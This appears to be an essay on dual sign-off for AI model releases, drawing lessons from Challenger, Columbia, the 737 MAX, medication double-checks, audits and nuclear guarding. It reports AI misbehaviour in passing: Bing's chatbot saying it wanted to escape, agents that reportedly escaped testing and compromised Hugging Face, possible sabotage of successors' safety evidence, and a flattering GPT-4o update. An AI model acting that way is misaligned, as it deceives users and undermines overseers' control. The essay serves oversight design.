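The objection never reached the officials who made the final decision. Mulloy thought that Thiokol had resolved it and that it was a matter for his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it, though people tend to say such things after a disaster.

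NASA had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference, according to a later chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The official with overall responsibility for safety had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

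### Columbia: a signature with little behind it

After the Challenger disaster, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. By 2003 that office was signing the certificate of flight readiness, so the shuttle programme had a version of dual sign-off. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

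The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the extra signature gave so little protection. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety reviews and decided how much reviewing to buy. Congress's audit office had warned about this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, so he was expected to independently assess his own work. Safety staff also had little capacity to run their own analyses. They could approve what the engineers gave them or argue against people who had more data, and during Columbia's last flight they were mostly silent.

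The reversal of roles from 1986 also happened again. Engineers worried about the foam asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety function hold one of "three keys" to each launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The board agreed that safety staff needed the power to stop a launch but considered the third key an imperfect solution. The programme may have spent years lowering the standard before anyone decides whether to launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The programme listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers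 had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would write the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, said in a report by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

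The board cited the US Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the Air Force, as evidence that this could work. Launches that the corporation had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checks from other differences between the rockets and the organisations flying them.

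#### What NASA built

NASA began by giving warrants to individual senior engineers, whose funding did not come from the programmes they reviewed. In April 2005, as NASA prepared for the first shuttle flight since the accident, some people privately complained about the time the reviews took, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Wayne Hale, who chaired the team managing the mission, praised the "serious independent engineering evaluation" the warrant holders provided. The complaints at least suggest that the reviewers weren't approving everything without scrutiny. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests, so that reviewers no longer had to depend on the programme's analysis.

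The later version of this system is looser than the board proposed, although NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes it as carrying out the recommendation. It has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. The head of the agency delegates power to them through the directors of its centres, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. They approve changes and waivers to the requirements they are responsible for, while the programme manager remains responsible for flying safely.

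The independence of NASA's technical authorities has limits. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes cases in which the programme manager must agree to the engineering authority's appointment. It also allows the engineering authority to serve as the project's systems engineering manager, on the grounds that suitable safeguards still prevent anyone from assessing their own work. The Columbia accident is a reason to doubt that such safeguards are enough.

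To keep responsibility from getting lost among all these people, NASA's *Waiver FAQs* requires it to rest with one identifiable individual, and requires the technical authorities to settle their differences before they give a programme binding instructions. Staff who think a decision is seriously wrong can also register a formal dissent, which the technical authorities are responsible for taking forward (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*).

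The system faced an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because astronauts on a damaged shuttle could have waited on the space station for rescue. Discovery landed safely, though that doesn't show Griffin was right about the odds. But unlike the people in his position in 1986, he knew that his two most senior technical advisers objected, and why.

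NASA still has trouble with these decisions. Its head, Jared Isaacman, has replaced two senior spaceflight managers over the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose astronauts had to come home on another spacecraft. *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* reports that an internal review and an advisory panel had both criticised how NASA made its decisions.

### Aviation: company staff signing for the regulator

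A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it chose these employees, paid them and decided on their promotions. In earlier decades the FAA had appointed such employees itself.

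Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it wrong readings.

In its September 2020 final report on the crashes, the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures are self-reported, but they are worrying because these employees' job was to represent the regulator.

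Some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft also didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. Even if they had resisted all pressure, they would have been judging an out-of-date description. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood the system well enough to assess it independently. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, so moving the decision to the regulator would not have fully solved the problem.

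In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. Those employees can speak to the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them, and the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical features.

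The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the authorised employees in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But although Congress had given these employees a protected channel to the regulator, managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed first.

### What carries over to AI

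The Qualified Person who signs off a batch of medicine has a much narrower decision to make than the person who signs off an AI model's safety. The Qualified Person only has to establish that the batch matches the approved product, because a regulator has already decided from clinical trials that the drug is safe enough to sell. AI developers have no agreed specification to test a new model against, so their safety signatory has to judge whether the model itself is acceptable, usually without the years of trials that a drug regulator would expect.

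Some AI releases look more like batches. When a company offers an approved model through a second cloud provider, the signatory can check that the model and its safeguards are unchanged. The 737 MAX shows why this check also matters for new models, since engineers may retrain a model or give it new tools after the safety tests.

The decision whether to release a new frontier model is closer to the one Thiokol faced. The model can do things that no earlier model could, so past experience is a poor guide, and the test results will probably be open to argument. But Thiokol's engineers could name a temperature at which they would be willing to launch. An AI safety signatory who can't say what evidence would be enough to approve release is asking for a delay with no obvious end, and will find it harder to resist a chief executive who wants a date.

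A drug company cannot repeal the rule that gives its quality unit its power, but an AI developer can usually rewrite its own policy, so the other sources of strength matter more. The Columbia board's proposal is the most useful to copy because it gave the second function control over exceptions. An AI company could likewise require the safety signatory's consent for any change to a capability threshold and any waiver of a required test. Otherwise, the product side could relax the standards one release at a time until the safety signatory had no grounds to refuse a launch.

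These cases are limited evidence because investigators look closely at an overruled warning when a disaster follows, but rarely when the flight lands safely. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times before the Challenger disaster, and the shuttle returned safely each time. Anyone judging those waivers by their results would have concluded that the engineers were too cautious.

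## How many errors a second signature catches

In most of the disasters described above, somebody noticed the danger but lost the argument. A second signatory can also fail by missing the same flaw as the first. How often that happens depends on how careful each signatory is and how much their blind spots overlap.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Call the probability that the first reviewer misses a serious flaw p, and the probability that the second misses it q. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

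pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term, pq, is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss a flaw. The second term adds the flaws that get past both because the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of an event with probability p.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both reviewers miss 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second catches 8 of those, compared with 16 if the misses were independent.

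If each reviewer is less careful because the other is also checking, and misses 35% of errors instead of 20%, then at the same correlation about 24% of errors get past both. One careful reviewer working alone would miss 20%, so adding the second signature lets more errors through.

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
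| 35% | 0 | 12% |
| 35% | 0.5 | 24% |

When the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second signature stops helping once each reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to about 31%. Independent reviewers could each miss up to about 45% of errors before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer who misses 20%.

The two reviewers' errors are correlated partly because both read the same evidence. For example, an evaluation team might never have tested whether a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili. If the test report contains no evidence of 10 in every 100 serious flaws, both signatories will miss those 10 however carefully they read it, and so would a third signatory with the same report.

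The formula assumes that one objection is enough to stop a release, so mistaken objections add up as well. If each signatory wrongly objects to 10% of harmless models, two independent signatories will hold back 19% of them, compared with 14.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Independent signatories therefore catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

### What happens when nurses check each other

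Hospitals are a good place to test this, because nurses double-check thousands of doses and researchers can count the errors. Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to verify a dose before the first nurse gives it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues for ending that requirement. In a study she led, published in 2021, observers watched 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

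Hospital policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got one. For 92.5% of the 3,563, the nurses shared information as they checked. If the first nurse announces that the syringe holds five milligrams, the second is more likely to read it that way.

The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase.

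The Sydney study can't settle whether independent checks work, because hardly anyone did one. It does show that a high compliance rate is poor evidence of independent checking, since more than nine in ten doses got a second check of some kind. As *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, a record that two nurses completed a check doesn't establish that they did it independently or with much attention.

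The results were better when nurses could choose. The policy made the second check optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, a significant difference. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, perhaps because they knew when they were unsure. But nurses who were doing only one task were also more likely to ask, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer distractions.

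#### Testing independent checks

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks directly, in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 sessions, two nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. Pairs caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone.

By the formula, the pairs would have caught about 89% of errors if both nurses had been as careful as they were alone and their misses had been unrelated. If they were just as careful in pairs but tended to miss the same errors, a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses would explain the shortfall. The true correlation was probably lower, because some nurses were less careful in pairs. Those with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker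 in a pair.

Experienced nurses gained the most from working in pairs, as their error detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among early-career nurses, the rate fell from 73% to 67%, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, these nurses must have checked less carefully in pairs, because two people should catch at least as many errors as one even if they share the same blind spots.

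Westbrook writes that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect planted errors than nurses working alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. She mentions the benefit for experienced nurses but leaves out the overall gain, which makes the case against double-checking look stronger than it is.

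#### Other hospital evidence

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, covered 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors.

The best evidence in favour of a second check comes from experiments. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found errors, compared with two of the 22 others. The relative improvement is large, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses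 with double-checking and 2.98 without. The trial's researchers doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

A second checker sometimes reviews a mistake without noticing it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together and noticed nothing wrong.

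Removing the second check may do little harm. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay, though a study of one unit could easily miss a small rise in rare, serious errors. A five-year NIHR-funded programme in England will test a safer form of single-checking in a multi-site trial (NIHR, 2025).

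A signatory approves an AI release a few times a year, while someone checking syringes does it many times a shift, so boredom should be less of a problem for the signatory. But the evidence for a release is far longer than a prescription, which makes it more tempting to start from a colleague's summary.

### Two people who want the same answer

Many companies and public bodies require two people to approve a payment or contract. This rule, known as the four-eyes principle, is meant to prevent corruption as well as mistakes. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich.

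One participant played a client, who could offer a bribe, and another played an official, who could accept or reject it. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour. The client gained 16 points from the favour, the official lost 4 and the public lost 24. To make the public's losses real, the experimenter took them out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

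In half the sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If that failed too, the honest choice won, so each official had a veto over corruption.

Clients and single officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. With two officials, the rate rose to 47% when each received the full bribe and to 42% when they split it. If each official had independently gone along with a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have gone through. If the two had always made the same decision, the rate would have stayed at 25%.

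Clients offered larger bribes when two officials had to share them, which explains part of the second figure. But in the version with the 47% rate, the offers were not significantly larger than those to single officials. Schikora analysed the messages and concluded that arguments about making money crowded out concern for the public. The discussion meant to give an honest official a chance to object seems to have helped the pair work out how to earn more.

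The experiment was small, with 16 groups in one of the two-official versions and 12 in the other, and participants earned about €14 on average. Both officials also gained from saying yes, so they resembled two product executives with the same launch bonus more than a product lead and a safety lead. The result is therefore only weak evidence against requiring a second signature, though it is a good reason to choose the second signatory carefully.

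*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) puts the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding that person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated, so two people with a shared interest do not always behave worse than one.

### Two audit firms and one report

In a joint audit, two independent accounting firms divide the work of checking a company's accounts, review each other's part and sign one report, for which both are liable. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues reviewed the research in *Joint Audit* (2013) and found little support for the idea that using two firms improves audits. They distinguish joint audits from audits signed by two partners of the same firm. Two partners share an employer, a set of methods and the client's fees, so they probably miss the same errors more often than two separate firms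 do.

Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 to 2004. Two studies there found no effect on audit quality. A comparison of similar companies in France, which requires joint audits, and Germany, which doesn't, also found no effect. The Danish researchers measured quality by abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor normal business can explain. A high figure can be a sign that managers have made the accounts look better than they should.

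The Swedish evidence is more favourable. Companies that chose to have two auditors had lower abnormal accruals, more cautious accounts and better credit ratings than companies with one. However, the companies that chose a second auditor may already have been more careful.

Marnet objects in *Joint Audit & quality* that much of this research relies on contested measures. Mazars, an audit firm that stands to gain work from joint audits, hosts his review. His objection is still reasonable, because a second auditor could prevent an occasional large fraud without changing average accruals much.

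Even so, many joint audits have involved less of a second check than the name suggests. Danish law did not specify how the two firms should divide the work, and one firm often billed more than 80% of the fees. In France, a 1993 report found that at 20 of the 100 largest companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession then banned the practice. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (Jemaa, Jeppesen and M’hirsi, 2023) found that large audit networks had been trying to get round the joint audit requirement in both countries since the 1980s.

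Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe two further problems. One auditor may rely on the other's work instead of doing their own, and a company may play the two off against each other, since each wants to keep the client. Similarly, a product lead could take a borderline test result to the more lenient signatory first, then use that approval to pressure the other.

Joint audits also seem to cost more. IFAC's *Joint Audit* compared 110 French companies with the British FTSE 100 in 2017 and found that audits cost 10% to 28% more in France for all but the largest companies, although other differences between the two countries may explain part of the gap.

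### When extra checkers backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan made the stronger claim that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the danger they are there to reduce. He gave three reasons. Guards can share a weakness, so that one failure defeats them all. They can shirk because others are on duty. The organisation can also overcompensate, taking bigger risks because it feels better protected.

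The formula already accounts for shared weaknesses as a higher correlation and for shirking as higher miss rates. It doesn't account for overcompensation, because that changes how many flawed models reach the reviewers. Suppose a single reviewer sees 10 dangerous models over several years and misses 20%, so 2 are released. Adding a second reviewer lowers the joint miss rate to 12%. If the product side trusts the extra check and proposes 20 dangerous models instead of 10, an average of 2.4 will be released.

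The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn accepted much of this in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that, unlike spare parts, guards affect each other's performance, and thought the problem arises almost anywhere that managers assign people to safety-critical tasks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's argument, in *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported only two of the three reasons. Shared weaknesses could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire. A simulation depends on its author's assumptions, so it can't establish how real guards behave.

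Sagan later described his exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical. In CISAC's *Insider Threats*, a 2017 talk at Stanford University, he said it had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which they wrote together, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This figure is evidence that guards can be part of the threat, but not that sites with more guards suffer more theft.

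#### AI agents as reviewers

AI agents now do some of the reviewing, and like people, they can each leave a problem for another to handle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight coders), running each setup about 30 times per model.

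With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Adding a reviewer who had to approve each piece of work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

The agents had divided up the work, and none of them took responsibility for the result. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of it in a second task, recommending news articles, where the gap was also smaller. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give the team a written safety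 specification.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were writing software rather than approving a release. Still, ordinary review failed, which is a reason to be cautious about using AI agents for the second check. Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same errors, so their agreement may add little assurance. Whoever does the review, the safety signatory should be accountable for the whole model, not just one section of the release form.

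### When a second check helps

The second signatory needs some evidence that the first did not produce. At an AI developer, this could be the original test records plus a few tests that the safety function designs and runs itself. The amount of extra testing needed depends on the model and the time available.

Each signatory should also reach a judgement and write it down, with reasons, before seeing the other's. Forming it privately is not enough, because the Munich officials did that and could still change their minds without explaining why to anyone outside the pair. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because one signatory may know something the other doesn't. Anyone who changes their view should add the reason to the record, so that a later reader can tell whether they changed it because of new evidence or pressure from a colleague.

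Finally, the second signatory should not gain from the launch. This affects their pay and promotion as well as whom they report to.

A company can estimate how much its second signature adds by planting known flaws in practice review files. Suppose it plants 40 flaws, each signatory misses 8, and 5 of those are missed by both. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would share only 1.6 misses on average, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.53. Forty flaws are too few for a precise estimate, and people may look harder when they suspect a test. But if the signatories keep missing the same things, the company should change what each of them reads before it adds a third signature.

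Independent double checks take time, and nurses in Westbrook's simulation overwhelmingly reported that they were not feasible on busy wards. An AI developer that requires them for every minor update will probably end up like the Sydney hospital, where staff almost always completed the required double check but rarely did so independently.

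## Which models and changes need both signatures

An AI developer changes its models far more often than it launches new ones. Engineers retrain a model, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or offer it in another country. If every change needed both signatures, the signatories would soon sign without reading what they were approving. The company therefore has to sort changes into those that need both signatures and those that can go out after ordinary engineering review.

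Triage matters so much because the safety signatory cannot refuse a release that never reaches her. Suppose product teams wrongly class 4 of every 10 dangerous changes as minor, so only six reach the signatories. If the two signatories together miss 12% of the dangerous changes they review, they would catch about 53% of the total. Even perfect signatories would catch only 60%. The team that fills in the form usually wants the launch, so it is more likely to call a serious change minor than to call a minor change serious.

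### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021, reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release. According to Microsoft (2023), the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks.

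In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chat feature in its Bing search engine on users in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the public test to November and reports that the chatbot was already misbehaving. Microsoft launched a limited preview of the new Bing the following February. Fortune (2023) recounted that the chatbot then told a New York Times columnist it was in love with him and wanted to escape the search engine.

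Microsoft's account of which model it had used in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing there in late 2020 with "earlier models", but did not specify what it was testing two years later. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first told the New York Times that the tests had used no OpenAI models. He then corrected himself and said that some tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

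Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch report.

An independent OpenAI director learned of the India test from an employee after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. That same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned the board had approved only one of them. TechCrunch counts the India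 test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

The test should have gone to review under the joint board's rule, because members of the public were using a new model through another company's product. But Microsoft controlled Bing and could start the test without OpenAI's signature. A developer that shares its models needs the same sign-off rule in its partner contracts, and preferably a technical lock that keeps unapproved models away from the public. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could insist on such a clause when reviewing major contracts.

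A small test can be a cautious way to find problems before a big launch, but it makes the launch safer only if someone with the power to delay the next stage reads the results. Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had informed its work on the new Bing, yet the chatbot behaved in similar ways at the February preview. A review might not have changed much. At the trial, Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

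### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could process much longer documents. It is reasonable to ask whether an update like that needs a full review. According to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need one. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so.

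Murati gave much the same account in a sworn deposition that the court saw in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view. She also testified that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but Murati is not a neutral witness. She now runs a competing company, and she said Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought her documents mostly confused her own story, though Field's subject was Altman's dismissal. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit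 against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not establish who was right about the review.

Even if Altman only misunderstood his lawyers, OpenAI's procedure was weak. The chief executive passed on a decision about scope by word of mouth, and his chief technology officer had to ask around to find out whether anyone had made it. Lawyers were also the wrong people to make that decision. They can advise on whether a law or contract requires a review, but it takes technical expertise to judge whether a model that reads longer documents is more dangerous.

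### Grok: new instructions for the same model

In 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, had two public failures without releasing a new model. On 14 May its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

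xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the posts to a code update that had been live for about 16 hours. The company said the update was separate from the underlying language model, and that obsolete code had made Grok likely to echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions had also told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

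If xAI had required two signatures only for new models, neither the May change nor the July change would have needed them. In May, someone could alter the live prompt without going through the company's review, so the deployment software should block any prompt change that has no recorded approval. In July, the fault came in through code, which xAI's promises about prompts did not clearly cover. A safer rule would require both signatures for any change that can noticeably alter what the model tells people or does for them, wherever engineers make it.

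### How the written frameworks treat each change

The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm rather than cases like Grok, and neither mentions system prompts or personality. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. A racist chatbot would not qualify, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users probably would not either. A company that wants its safety signatory to approve changes like these has to add them to the scope explicitly.

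New models are the simplest case. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release externally, even if the release is only a test in one country. Anthropic publishes separate analyses between Risk Reports only for significantly more capable models. If an update is no more capable but refuses fewer dangerous requests, its analysis could wait months for the next report, unless the RSO counts the update's release as a decision that needs approval.

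OpenAI's framework has a similar gap for updates. When engineers fine-tune a model (train it further for a purpose) or compress it, the framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures if the original was below the "High" capability threshold, unless the company has reason to believe the new version is significantly more capable. The framework does cover updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it requires automated capability tests only for models it covers, so OpenAI might not run the tests that would reveal an unexpected increase. OpenAI could close this gap by running the automated tests on every retrained version and using the results to decide whether it needs a full review.

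New tools and wider access can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run code. OpenAI's framework covers adding significant new features, letting customers fine-tune a model, and releasing its weights, if the change means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone could copy them once they were released.

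Neither company's framework lists a new country or group of customers as a trigger in itself. That is usually reasonable, but only if the safeguards still work. If engineers have tested the misuse classifiers only in English and Spanish, launching in Bangladesh creates a new risk. Moving from trusted customers to the general public can matter even more. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let sufficiently trusted users have a model under access controls and monitoring, but required the model to pass intensive attack testing before general access. Approval to release a model to trusted users should therefore not count as approval to release it to the public.

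Some companies also sort by use. The same model may need much more review for advising on drug doses than for drafting emails. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company has a team that advises on high-impact and higher-risk uses, and saw notable growth in healthcare and science in 2024.

### Why internal use needs its own decision

A developer usually uses a new model internally before releasing it, and the model can do harm before release. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported that AI agents that escaped from testing in July 2026 compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though the agents had not been publicly launched.

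Anthropic is also concerned that AI systems its staff use extensively could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. For example, if a model writes the code that scores the next model's safety tests, a flaw in the first model could make the second look safer than it is. When the signatories meet to discuss a public release, they may then be relying on evidence that an unapproved model helped to produce.

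Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models whose risks from sabotage or automated research are significantly greater than before. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This minimum is useful because anyone can check whether a model is used this way, whereas people can disagree about which risks are significantly greater.

Anthropic's rule mainly requires a report, though, which can come after staff have started using the model. More of the conditions in OpenAI's framework apply before use. The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its AI can do. If a model reaches the High threshold for cyber capabilities, OpenAI requires safeguards for large-scale internal use, to protect against misbehavior by the model itself. At the higher Critical threshold, it requires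 safeguards even during development.

A dual sign-off process should require both signatures before a model gets access to the company's code, passwords or training systems, or starts working for long periods without supervision. The research leaders who sign for internal use have a conflict of interest too, because their own teams want the tool. The safety signatory can't demand full test results before anyone runs the model, since testers have to run it to get them. She can first approve the isolation and monitoring for the tests, then decide about everyday use once she has the results.

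### A triage table

The table below is a starting point for a company that releases frontier models. A change in the last column still goes through engineering review and into a log that the safety function can read.

| Kind of change | Both signatures | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Always | Never |
| Fine-tuned or compressed version | Automated tests find more dangerous ability or weaker refusals | Results stay within limits agreed in advance |
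| System prompt or personality | The change affects safety instructions, or noticeably alters behaviour for most users | Corrections to wording or layout |
| New tools | The model can now run code, spend money or act in other systems | A calculator or a read-only list of public holidays |
| Wider access | The company releases weights, allows fine-tuning, loosens safeguards or enters a market where it has not tested them | A second cloud provider offers the same model with the same safeguards |
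| Limited test | Anyone outside the company uses an unapproved model | An approved model gets a new screen design |
| Internal use | The model gets sensitive access or works unsupervised | Isolated tests under an approved plan |

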